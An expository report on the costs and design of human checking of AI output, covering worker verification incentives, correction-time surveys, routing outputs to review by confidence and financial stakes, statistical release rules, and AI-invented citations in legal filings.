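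Efficient workers can make a different jump. With β = 0.8, a worker does everything by hand until α reaches about 0.35, then moves every task to the AI and immediately starts checking with an effort of about 0.75, because lighter checking would make the AI worse than working by hand. The institution's payoff falls slightly, from 7.2 to 7.0, even though the worker has become better at checking. Only the move between checked and unchecked AI is gradual, with checks getting shorter as α falls until they stop.

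A better AI can also leave the institution worse off. When the AI's success rate is 65%, a worker with β = 0.8 who cannot spot errors prefers working by hand, for a payoff of 3.5 compared with 3.1 from using the AI. If the success rate rises to 70%, the payoff from using the AI rises to 3.8, so the worker switches. The institution's payoff then drops from 7.2 to 6.2 because the AI still makes more mistakes than the worker did.

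The obvious remedy is to pay people for checking, and it helps. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, a worker with β = 0.5 starts checking at an α of about 0.14 instead of 0.18. But a reward cannot make someone who doesn't recognise errors good at checking, and the paper finds that improving a worker's α is usually a cheaper way to reach the required standard than improving β. The institution also has to see the checking to reward it. Fahn and Li recommend making this work visible, so that catching a subtle error counts as an achievement.

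The model is theoretical, and its default numbers are chosen to make the effects easy to see. The example also assumes that the AI is less accurate than the worker. If the AI is at least as accurate, handing over tasks unchecked no longer harms the institution, although workers may still check less than it would like. Workers who overestimate the AI increase the harm, because they hand over more tasks and check less than its actual accuracy justifies.

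The paper also fits the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert diagnosis on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 39.5% and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. The paper calculates from this that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the percentages represent 17, 15 and 14 cases, so the 9% estimate depends on a difference of one X-ray. The paper also assumes that the clinician checked exactly as much as was worthwhile, yet concludes that the clinician should not have used the AI at all. The example shows how an institution could fit the model to its own records, which is all the paper claims for it, but it doesn't test whether workers behave as the model predicts.

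### Leaving the checking to other people

When a worker skips a check, the next person to use the document often finds an error or has to spend time making sure there isn't one. *AI Debt* argues that most evaluations miss this extra work because they measure how much faster the immediate user works.

The term "AI debt" comes from "technical debt", programmers' name for shortcuts that make software quicker to write but harder to change later. AI debt builds up when people produce AI work faster than they validate it, and those who create the debt are often not the ones who have to correct the work. In an office, the principal would be the work of correcting a document, and the interest would be the extra work that accumulates while other people rely on the uncorrected version.

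Suppose an analyst saves 15 minutes by not checking a report, then sends it to eight colleagues. If each of them spends ten minutes working out whether an odd figure is correct, the firm has spent 80 minutes to save 15, even though the analyst's own productivity has gone up. All of this time is the firm's, but it is spread across eight other people, so nobody will think to count it as V. If the recipients are judges or customers, their checking time becomes a displaced cost.

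TechRound reports on a survey of accountants in Britain in which 44% said they spend up to three hours a month correcting AI mistakes, and 39% said between four and ten hours. Many of the mistakes begin with clients who follow advice from public AI tools, and correcting them can mean rebuilding records and rewriting filings. This leads to unexpected bills for those clients and delays for the accountants' other clients.

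*AI Debt* proposes remedies adapted from software teams, including registers of outstanding debt, review gates, automatic tests of citations and rights for recipients. A right to send back unchecked work seems especially promising, because the person who skipped the checking would then have to do it. The paper is conceptual, however, and does not estimate how large the debt is.

### Surveys of time lost to correction

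The best-known estimate, from Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, puts the loss at 37% of the time AI saves. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, hired Hanover Research to survey 3,200 people in November 2025. All worked full-time at companies with revenue of at least $100 million and used AI or were exposed to it at work. Half were directors or more senior. Among the other half, 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week.

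The 37% figure compares the time respondents estimated they saved by using AI themselves with the time they estimated they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output they received from others. It is therefore a poor measure of how long people take to check their own drafts. It is closer to a measure of AI debt within companies, and checking one's own drafts may take additional time.

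Later accounts blur the distinction. On its blog, Workday describes the lost time as time spent reviewing, fixing and reworking AI outputs. The report's figure of 1.5 weeks a year for each highly engaged employee also becomes nearly two weeks for every employee. The report's claim that only 14% of employees consistently come out ahead is hard to reconcile with a loss of 37%, which should leave most people with a gain.

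Tech.co, a business technology site, arrived at 26% from its own survey of 300 owners and chief executives of small and medium-sized businesses. The survey asked how long they spend "reviewing, editing, or fact-checking" for every hour of AI use. Tech.co took the midpoint of each range of answers and averaged them, which gave about 16 minutes. That is 26% of the time spent using AI, though the article presents it as 26% of the time saved. If an hour with AI saves three hours of work, 16 minutes is about 9% of the saving. If the hour saves half an hour of work, 16 minutes is about half of the saving.

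Tech.co also found that respondents who spent less than five minutes on review saved the least time. Checking may save more time than it takes, or people who use AI for trivial tasks may have little to check and little time to save.

Surveys of accountants also suggest that people are checking a lot without showing what it costs:

- The software marketplace Capterra surveyed accountants for a 2026 report. According to the Earmark Podcast, 89% said AI was delivering a return on investment, nearly half checked every output and a third caught errors at least half the time. This doesn't imply an error rate of 50%, since "errors" may include trivial ones.
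- McNamara (2026), in *Productivity and efficiency boom, but AI yet to impact firm growth*, describes a survey of 434 Australian accountants and bookkeepers by The Access Group, a software company. About a quarter reported saving at least a week and a half a year, but firms were not gaining capacity at the same rate as individuals.

Reports about office workers in general can be more dramatic. The headline of Cawley (2026), *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, implies that correction takes up more than half of the working week. Workday's figure for its highly engaged employees is 1.5 weeks a year, or about 3% of their time. These figures are too far apart to be measures of the same thing.

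Self-reported time savings are weak evidence. Respondents have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and the reported saving depends on that guess. They may also have reasons to exaggerate. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees overstate how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. If reported savings are too high, a loss expressed as a percentage of them is too low. Many of these surveys also come from companies that sell software, or advice about it, to the managers who read the results.

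Records are better evidence than surveys alone. Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs* describes a study that combined a survey of 277 accountants with hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 firms. The accountants who used generative AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not. But firms and people that adopt AI early may already have been more productive, and the transactions came from a supplier of AI accounting software.

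A randomised trial avoids that problem. In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey cites one in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 19% slower on their own projects, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The tools in that trial are now out of date. An institution that wants a value for V would do better to time its own staff on a random selection of tasks, with and without AI, than to borrow any of these percentages.

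### Why the gap widens as models improve

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to become the main limit on what an economy gains from AI. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long a decision's consequences take to appear. They call the difference between what AI can do cheaply and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap".

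When AI output grows faster than an office's capacity to check it, the office can check a smaller share of it. A reviewer who needs 15 minutes per document can check 32 in an eight-hour day. If the AI system produces 40 documents a day, the reviewer can check 80% of them. At 400 documents a day the share is 8%, and at 4,000 it is below 1%. Catalini and colleagues call this the "verifiable share".

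Better models also widen the gap by taking on longer tasks. Early uses of AI were mostly tasks where a person could judge the result in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. A long analysis takes far longer to judge. Catalini and colleagues sort work into four zones.

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
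| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The main worry is work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Because much of the risk falls on others, a company can gain by releasing this work unchecked. Competition adds to this pressure, because a firm that checks will be slower than rivals that don't. Using AI to check AI only partly solves the problem, since the two systems' errors may be correlated.

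Better models make fewer errors, and an institution needs to check work only when the error rate is above a certain threshold. If errors become rare fast enough, a large share of unchecked work does no harm. But that threshold falls as errors become more expensive to reverse, so unchecked work is most dangerous if institutions respond to better models by giving them more consequential work.

The other objection is that the cost of checking is not fixed. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language with almost no human effort, however long the proof is. Fahn and Li argue that software teams can no longer rely on reading code line by line, and that the best teams now put their effort into writing specifications and tests beforehand. Frey makes a similar distinction: AI can speed up work when outputs are easy to test and errors do little harm, but otherwise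 certifying the result becomes the bottleneck. Much institutional work is hard to test in this way. No program can establish whether an insurer was fair to refuse a claim, so for such work the argument of Catalini and colleagues still seems right.

### How people lose the ability to check

The supply of good checkers may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become experts through years of routine work, which AI takes over first. They call the result the "missing junior loop". Meanwhile, senior staff turn their knowledge into data that trains the systems that may replace them. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray mentions research, cited by Catalini and colleagues, that found employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That is consistent with the argument, but employment can fall for other reasons, and it will take years to see whether there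 are fewer experts.

Experts can lose skill too. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, cites an observational study of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After they began using AI assistance, the share of their unassisted procedures in which they found a certain type of growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other researchers have disputed whether the AI caused the fall.

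Bauer uses a formula, which he credits to earlier work, for the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill. Let *h* be that share and π the AI's failure rate. People gain skill at a rate φ when they work on a case that the AI gets wrong, and lose it at a rate γ on cases where they merely approve the AI's answer. Their skill holds steady or grows if

φ·π·h ≥ γ·(1 − h)

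and solving for h gives the minimum share:

h = γ / (φ·π + γ)

A more reliable AI requires more human work because it fails less often, so people see fewer of the cases from which they learn. If γ/φ is 0.05, meaning that people lose skill at a twentieth of the rate at which they learn from failures, the minimum share of human work is 20% when the AI fails in 20% of cases and 71% when it fails in 2%. Bauer's own estimates are higher, at 75% for software development and 92% for radiology, because he assumes much faster forgetting.

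These results depend on the assumption that only failures teach. Bauer tests it by supposing that checking a correct output also teaches, at a fraction κ of the rate for a failure. The minimum share becomes

h = γ / (φ·(κ + π·(1 − κ)) + γ)

With γ/φ still at 0.05, this gives the following shares.

| AI failure rate | Only failures teach (κ = 0) | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
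| 10% | 33% | 21% | 8% |
| 5% | 50% | 26% | 9% |
| 2% | 71% | 30% | 9% |

The share still rises as the AI improves, but at κ = 0.5 the rise is too small to matter. Even a κ of 0.1 cuts the highest figure by more than half. If a correct case is as informative as a failure, the share is about 5% regardless of the failure rate.

Bauer believes that κ is close to zero, citing an experiment in which AI suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings by inexperienced readers of medical images from 79.7% to 19.8%. But that experiment measures how easily a suggestion can mislead a reader, not how much the reader learns from checking one. Students and apprentices learn a lot from ordinary cases that nobody got wrong, which suggests that κ is well above zero when people work through a case. It may be close to zero when they only glance at the answer and approve it. Bauer calls κ the most valuable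 parameter to estimate.

The formula also uses the share of cases read with AI rather than the number read unaided. If AI allows a department to handle three times as many cases, a radiologist who reads a third of them unaided gets as much practice as before, yet the formula counts the other two-thirds as a cause of forgetting.

The savings depend heavily on the answer. In the earlier example, checked AI saves about $52 per output when 5% of outputs are wrong. If the institution must have people do half the work to preserve its checkers' skill, the average saving falls to $26. Under the strict version of the formula, the average saving falls to $17 at an error rate of 2%, so a more accurate AI saves less money. With κ at 0.5, the saving at that rate is still about $54.

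An institution could also train its checkers by planting known errors in the outputs they review. If checkers learn as much from planted errors as from real ones, raising the share of faulty cases from 2% to 10% would cut the strict minimum from 71% to 33%. Planting errors would take some staff time, but the share that checkers catch would give a direct estimate of d.

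## Choosing which outputs a person should check

When 2% of outputs are wrong, a person who checks everything reads 49 correct outputs for each faulty one. Checking only selected outputs can save most of that effort if the institution can tell in advance which outputs are likely to be wrong and which mistakes would be serious.

### How routing works

A typical system has four steps.

1. A program gives each output a score, usually an estimate of the chance that it is right.
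2. The institution sets a threshold.
3. The system releases outputs that score above the threshold and escalates the others, which means sending them to a person who checks the output or does the task from scratch.
4. Staff review a random sample of the released outputs to find out how many are wrong.

Institutions can easily skip the last step because reviewers normally see only the outputs the system has flagged. Without that step, nobody knows whether the threshold works.

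Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a small predictor to estimate from a language model's internal state whether its answer was right. The model answered 81% of the test questions correctly. With the threshold for releasing an answer set at 0.5, 95% of the released answers were correct, and the system released 76% of all the correct answers. It therefore released about 65% of all answers and escalated the rest to a person, and more than half of the escalated answers were correct.

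They also asked the model to state its own confidence. These stated confidences were better calibrated than the predictor's scores, meaning that on average they were closer to the actual share of correct answers. But they took only eight different values across 10,705 answers, and at the same threshold the system released almost every answer, errors included. Because 81% of the answers were correct, a score of 81% for every answer would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The test used one small model and mostly one set of questions, so the percentages may not carry over to office work. The difference between calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones does carry over, and it matters when buying a system because an institution can correct poor calibration afterwards but can't correct a score that fails to separate them.

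Some systems let the model decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and estimated how accurate each model's predictions had to be before it acted alone at least half the time. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. These models are now old, but a buyer would have had to test for such differences, because neither size nor developer predicted them.

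The models also overestimated their own accuracy in about two-thirds of the conditions tested. After training on worked calculations, one model almost always made the cheaper choice when it was told how accurate its prediction was likely to be, and did so about 84% of the time when it wasn't. Estimating the chance of error is harder than comparing the costs.

### When an output deserves a check

The checking threshold, the error rate above which checking pays for itself, also works for a single output. Let *eᵢ* be the chance that output *i* is wrong and *Lᵢ* the loss if someone later reverses it. Rearranging the threshold formula shows that a check is worth its cost, *V*, when

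eᵢ·d·(q·Lᵢ − R) > V

The left side multiplies the chance of an error, *eᵢ*, by the chance that the checker catches it and by the expected loss avoided, minus the cost of rework. Confidence supplies only *eᵢ*. Four invented bills show what happens when an institution ignores the other two factors. They use the values from the worked example, where a check costs $15.

| Bill | Chance of error | Loss on reversal | Expected saving from a check | Saving after paying for the check |
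|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | $200 | $6 | −$9 |
| B | 10% | $2,000 | $75 | $60 |
| C | 3% | $20,000 | $239 | $224 |
| D | 1% | $2,000 | $8 | −$7 |

A reviewer who starts with the least certain bill checks bill A first, though that check costs more than it saves. The reviewer reaches bill C third, though checking it is worth more than checking all the others together. No single confidence threshold can sort these bills correctly, because the probability of error that justifies a check falls from 47% for a loss of $200 to 0.2% for a loss of $20,000.

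Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule that accounts for reviewers' own mistakes. If reviewed items are still wrong 1% of the time, then reviewing an item with a 0.5% chance of error isn't worthwhile even if the review is free, because it makes an error more likely.

The costs vary widely between kinds of work. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated that a review in online content moderation costs about 64% as much as an error. They based the cost of a review on reviewers' pay and the cost of an error on the customers a company would lose. At those prices, checking a decision saves money only if it has more than about a 64% chance of being wrong, assuming reviewers catch every error.

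The rule also assumes the institution has enough reviewers. If it doesn't, an extra check delays everything behind it in the queue, and *Queue & AI* (2026) counts that delay as part of the cost of checking. If delay added $30 to the $15 in the example, the threshold for a $2,000 loss would rise from 2% to 6%. If reviewers' hours are fixed, the institution should also rank outputs by the saving per minute of checking, since checking one long file can use the time needed to check several short ones.

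How easily a reviewer can fix an error may matter too. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test of 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and assumed that people could review 20%. Ranking by risk alone caught almost the same number of errors as ranking by risk, ease of repair and impact together. But with the combined ranking, the reviewer could correct about 102 of the errors directly from the evidence, compared with 43 when ranking by risk alone.

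The combined ranking left more of the serious errors unreviewed. In one run it never selected an answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because such errors are hard to repair. Park and colleagues give no credit for withholding a bad answer. In the cost formula, a hard-to-repair error has a higher *R*, but catching it still avoids *q*·*L*. Ease of repair should therefore decide the order only when losses are small or similar.

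### Money at stake or model confidence

The most detailed comparison of the two approaches comes from hospital billing. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, used records from a Boston hospital, where admissions averaged about 16 diagnosis codes each. These codes help determine an admission's payment group, and so the fixed amount the hospital receives for it. The best of the six specialised coding models they compared in full found 57% of the correct codes, and 61% of the codes it assigned were correct.

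Their risk measure weights each code by the average payment level of the admissions where it appears, relative to the average for all admissions. For each admission, they added the weights of the codes the model missed to half the weights of the codes it wrongly added, and multiplied the total by the admission's own payment level. They then simulated a reviewer who corrects every error in a chosen share of admissions.

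| Basis for choosing admissions | Fall in risk measure, 10% reviewed | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 20.0% | 50.1% |
| Lowest model confidence | 8.0% | 19.7% | 55.6% |
| Most money at stake (estimated) | 27.2% | 43.2% | 75.4% |
| Most money at stake (known in hindsight) | 30.1% | 47.4% | 79.4% |

When reviewers checked 20% of admissions, choosing admissions by the money at stake reduced the risk measure more than twice as much as choosing by confidence, which did no better than choosing at random. Money-based review worked almost as well for the weakest model, reducing its risk by 42.0%, as for the best. If reviewers missed 30% of the errors in the admissions they checked, the reduction fell from 43.2% to 30.2%, still well above what random review achieved with reviewers who caught every error.

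These percentages do not measure money saved. To see whether the weights reflected actual payments, Chen and colleagues took 20 codes with high weights or high total exposure, removed them one at a time and recalculated the payment group. Only 6 of the 20 ever changed it. Removing the code for pneumonia caught from a ventilator, which had one of the higher weights, changed nothing in 114 admissions. The measure shows that an error occurred in an expensive admission, which is different from showing that the error was expensive. (Several errors together might change a payment where one would not, but the test did not cover that.)

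The comparison also favours money-based review by design, because the simulation ranks admissions by an estimate of the same measure it uses to judge the result. Money-based review did improve ordinary coding accuracy too, from 0.593 to 0.742 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while confidence-based and random review both reached about 0.68. But the money measure adds up errors, so it probably favours admissions with many codes, which take longer to check, and the simulation counts admissions rather than hours.

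Confidence-based review failed not only because it ignored money but also because it found hardly more errors than random review. The models' confidence in individual codes was well calibrated, but Lonkar warns that reliable scores for parts of a document do not necessarily combine into a reliable score for the whole. A better way of combining the scores might have narrowed the gap.

The study is a simulation on records from 2008 to 2019, and its main models predate current language models. Chen and colleagues also tested three small language models, but on only 200 admissions. They did not model reviewers who introduce new mistakes. The study therefore supports including stakes in the ranking, but the 43.2% is not a forecast. A hospital could estimate the stakes more accurately by running its payment software with and without each doubtful code and including the difference in *Lᵢ*.

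### How much evidence a release rule needs

Even a good scoring method needs a threshold, and someone has to show that the outputs above it are good enough. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one model answers questions about financial reports and a stronger one scores each answer from 0 to 1. If the score is below the threshold, the first model gets feedback and tries again, up to ten times. If no answer reaches the threshold, the question goes to a human expert.

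A release rule in this system sets the minimum score and the number of attempts allowed. Cho and Sun compared several rules on 1,476 difficult questions.

| Minimum score | Attempts allowed | Questions released | Wrong among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 31.71% | 13.46% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 62.87% | 14.44% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 2.17% | 6.25% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 18.29% | 1.48% |

Allowing a second attempt at a minimum score of 0.90 almost doubled the share of answers released and raised the error rate by only one percentage point, but that rate includes the answers that would have been released anyway. The percentages imply that the second attempt released 460 more answers, of which 71, or 15.4%, were wrong. In the worked example, where an uncaught error costs $1,000 and an employee's output costs $80, each extra answer would cost the institution $155 on average, about $75 more than giving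 the question to an employee.

Releasing only answers with a perfect score cut the error rate to 1.48%. At the same prices, each answer released under this rule would save about $64, but fewer than one question in five would qualify. More attempts did not always raise the error rate. Under this rule, later attempts added 238 answers, only two of them wrong. An institution cannot predict these effects from the scores, so it has to measure errors separately for each rule.

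Cho and Sun decide whether to release anything by starting from the error rate the institution will tolerate. Experts judge a sample of the answers the rules would release. For each rule, they then calculate the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. With a limit of 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 45 answers is 0.95⁴⁵, or just under 10%. A rule tested on its own would therefore need 45 correct answers out of 45 to pass at 90% confidence.

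Cho and Sun tested 30 rules, combining three minimum scores with ten limits on attempts. With that many rules, a bad one could easily pass by luck, so they made each test strict enough to keep the chance of approving any rule that breaks the error limit below 10%. A rule that allows all ten attempts needs 88 answers without an error to pass, or 128 with one. The method then uses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule is approved, every question goes to an expert.

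On a broader set of 8,495 questions with a 5% error limit, the method released nothing in 27 of 30 repetitions when it had 1,000 evaluations. With 5,000 evaluations, it released answers to 24.17% of the questions on average, and about 1.2% of those answers were wrong. On the difficult questions, even 800 evaluations never led to an approval at the 5% limit, although the perfect-score rule's measured error rate was far below 5%. An evaluation counts towards a rule only if the rule would have released that answer. The perfect-score rule released few answers, so few evaluations counted towards it.

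At $15 each, 5,000 evaluations cost $75,000. If employees would otherwise do every task, the savings from released answers would cover this after about 4,600 tasks at the worked example's prices. An institution that already checks every output would save only about $6 per released answer, but it could use its ordinary checks as the evaluations. Those checks would have to catch more errors than the example's, because a checker who misses a fifth of the errors makes every rule look safer than it is.

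Combining people with AI evaluators could also cut the cost. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an AI judge some items and sent a person only those where a second opinion was worth the cost. In their simulations, this cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using AI alone or people alone.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) applies a similar guarantee to invoices and other business documents. It uses a separate set of documents to choose the threshold so that errors among approved fields stay within a limit. Tight limits require many checks. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 2,995 checks with no errors, and more if many of the documents use one supplier's template.

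Cho and Sun's result has other limits. The case study used a benchmark's answer key instead of expert judgment, after the researchers had corrected the key and removed 377 questions with unreliable answers. The guarantee holds only while the models and the mix of questions stay the same. A cap on the error rate treats all errors alike, so an institution with a few outputs where an error would be very expensive would need a separate cap for those, or would have to check them regardless of their scores.

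### Whether evaluation pays for itself

The regular evaluation that keeps a release rule reliable costs money, and its benefits are hard to see. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) tried to work out whether such evaluation repaid its cost at micro1, a recruitment firm whose AI system conducts job interviews by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026 and were paid a total of $7,806 a month.

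For the benefit, Zhang and Esposito counted support tickets, the complaints that candidates file when something goes wrong. By September, candidates were filing about 1,400 interview-related tickets a month. If these tickets had kept pace with tickets about other technical problems since May, there would have been about 1,800, so the fall was 428 a month. The share of this fall that the programme must have caused to break even is

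cost of the programme / (tickets avoided × cost of one ticket)

The firm did not record what a ticket costs. If a ticket costs the firm $100, the share is 7,806 / 42,800, or 18%. It rises to 36% at $50 and 73% at $25.

The larger uncertainty is how much of the fall the programme caused. The firm evaluated the whole system, so there are no unevaluated interviews for comparison. Evaluation, however accurate, is useful only if someone acts on it, and the engineers' records don't show that anyone did. Software changes were no more common in the week after reviewers reported their findings than chance would predict, and no change cited a finding. Reviewers reported about every two weeks, but the live system received only three significant updates in five months.

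The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline. Interview tickets did not clearly fall over the period, but they grew more slowly than the other category while the number of interviews roughly doubled. Starting the comparison in June instead of May would put the reduction near 1,900 a month, but averaging over June to September would make it much smaller than 428. Candidates may also have become more or less willing to complain, since the firm was recruiting through different channels by the end of the summer.

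The cost also leaves out the time engineers spent fixing the problems. If that time cost as much as the reviewers, the programme would have to be responsible for 36% of the fall in tickets to break even at $100 a ticket. Zhang and Esposito suggest recording which finding prompted each change and deliberately varying the amount of evaluation over time. Both would have to start before anyone needs to know how much of the fall the programme caused.

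The study also shows how reviewers can distort the error rates that routing depends on. Two reviewers scoring interviews from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the system's measured improvement of 0.53. When the stricter reviewer joined in May, the raw scores stopped rising although the system was getting better. A firm that compared raw scores might have tightened its release rule for no reason. Having two reviewers score part of every batch lets a firm separate differences in reviewer strictness from changes in the system.

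Evaluations also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that about five weeks after an evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether the system had changed as much as it did after its biggest update. The plausible range is 1 to 21 weeks, and the estimate applies to one system. But a release rule that took months of expert evaluations to approve may need new evidence soon after it comes into use.

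## Legal work: false citations found by courts and opponents

A legal brief goes to an opponent whose job is to find fault with it and a judge who must decide whether it is right. Both can look up the earlier court decisions it cites, so an invented one is easy to expose, and the opponent has a lot to gain from pointing it out. By contrast, an auditor may never check a clinic's incorrect bill.

### From draft to penalty

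Elrod (2026) describes one case in full in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Jennifer Elrod is chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A lower court had ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay their opponents about $33,000 for suing without a proper investigation. A colleague of the lawyer wrote the last brief in the appeal.

| Step | Who spends time |
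|---|---|
| About September 2025: the colleague drafts the brief with AI and files it without checking it | The colleague, though less than if she had written it herself |
| The court compares the brief with the cases it cites | The court, which finds 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements |
| 18 December: the court issues an order to show cause, which requires her to explain why it should not punish her | The court, then the colleague, who blames public versions of the cases |
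| The court disbelieves her and sends more questions | The colleague again, then the court, which searches three free databases for the summaries she says misled her |
| 18 February 2026: the court fines her $2,500 | Three judges, who publish an opinion |

Assuming a lawyer's time costs $120 an hour, the fine would pay for about 21 hours of work. The firm still won the appeal because the court decided in January that the first lawyer had not had a fair chance to defend himself. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks such cases, told the news agency AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

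When an opponent finds a false citation, much of the cost falls on the opponent's client, who pays for the search unless a court orders reimbursement. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites several courts that consider opponents, law clerks and judges badly placed to do this checking. Lawyers who did not check their citations often say they had no time.

The process can also take much longer. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) describes a contract dispute in which both sides filed invented citations. The judge, Sharion Aycock, ordered the lawyers to explain themselves in December 2025, heard them in January and ruled in June. Two of the four lawyers said they never used AI but had put their names on colleagues' work without checking it. A third was a partner in a firm whose written policy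 required lawyers to verify AI output.

### How often models invent citations

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests to draft a legal document to eight versions of ChatGPT, each the free default at some point, and looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if the name belonged to one case and the reference to another. The hallucination rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024. It was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, and the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

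These rates are per citation, but a firm relies on whole filings. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, 13% of documents would contain at least one false citation at GPT-4o's rate and 53% at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, so the true shares should be lower, but still well above the per-citation rates.

The experiment may overstate the error rate because Liu and colleagues reconstructed the requests from filings that had already got someone into trouble, and these may be harder than ordinary legal work. It may also understate the rate because they did not count real cases cited for something the court never decided. They also found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose more obscure ones. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. Obscure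 cases take longer to check, so *V* can rise even when the error rate falls.

Legal research software companies tried to solve the problem by making their systems search a database of real cases before answering. In a preregistered test by a Stanford team, these tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The test is now dated, and it measured hallucinations per answer, so its results are not comparable with a rate per citation. Lawyers continue to get into trouble using specialised tools. In January 2026, a Pennsylvania judge fined a lawyer $4,000 for eight fake citations that came from a leading research tool, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026).

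*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested newer models on the narrower skill of noticing that the right authority is missing. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion with its description of a cited earlier case removed, and the model picks the right description from five. Demir took out the right answer in 1,670 of 5,314 questions and added the option "none of these".

Six text-generating models still chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and GPT-4o-mini, an old model, did worst. Four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong description in 30% to 61%. Jev, the most cautious of the ten, also answered "none of these" for 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, while no text-generating model did so for more than 8%. Demir used mostly small, cheap models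 with little or no reasoning, so the leading models may do better. When Gemini's answer was accepted only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell by half, but more questions went to a person.

### How well automatic checkers work

Software could take over some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed before 2022, added some case descriptions written by language models, and asked AI agents with search tools to find the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest detection rate, while Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms.

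| | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Found: case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Found: name and reference do not match | 100% | 84% |
| Found: quotation altered | 95% | 72% |
| Found: case does not support the point | 83% | 66% |
| Found: wrong page number | 53% | 4% |
| Found: all errors | 84% | 63% |
| Share of flags that were right | 41% | 76% |

About a quarter of the citations in the data were false, far more than in a normal brief. In a brief with 50 citations, one of them false, GPT-5 would raise roughly 20 false alarms and Claude Code about three if they flagged correct citations as often as they did in the test. A lawyer would have to check each one, so even a tool that finds nearly every false citation may save little time.

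Some false alarms come from gaps in public records. The test included 132 correct citations that the free database CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as false, Claude Code 11% and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash 66%. Commercial databases fill many of the gaps but can cost up to $100 per query. The checkers also found more than ten human errors in the original briefs, such as misspelt names and swapped digits.

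Checking whether a case exists is now easy, and *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes legal judgement. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the appeal deadline is 30 days. An AI system may say yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but another part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is involved. A person who got this answer on day 40 might drop an appeal that was still open, and no judge or opponent would see the mistake.

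### What the case counts leave out

Charlotin's public database is the usual source for the number of court matters involving false citations. Demir cites a count of 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) gives a total of 2,334 by late November.

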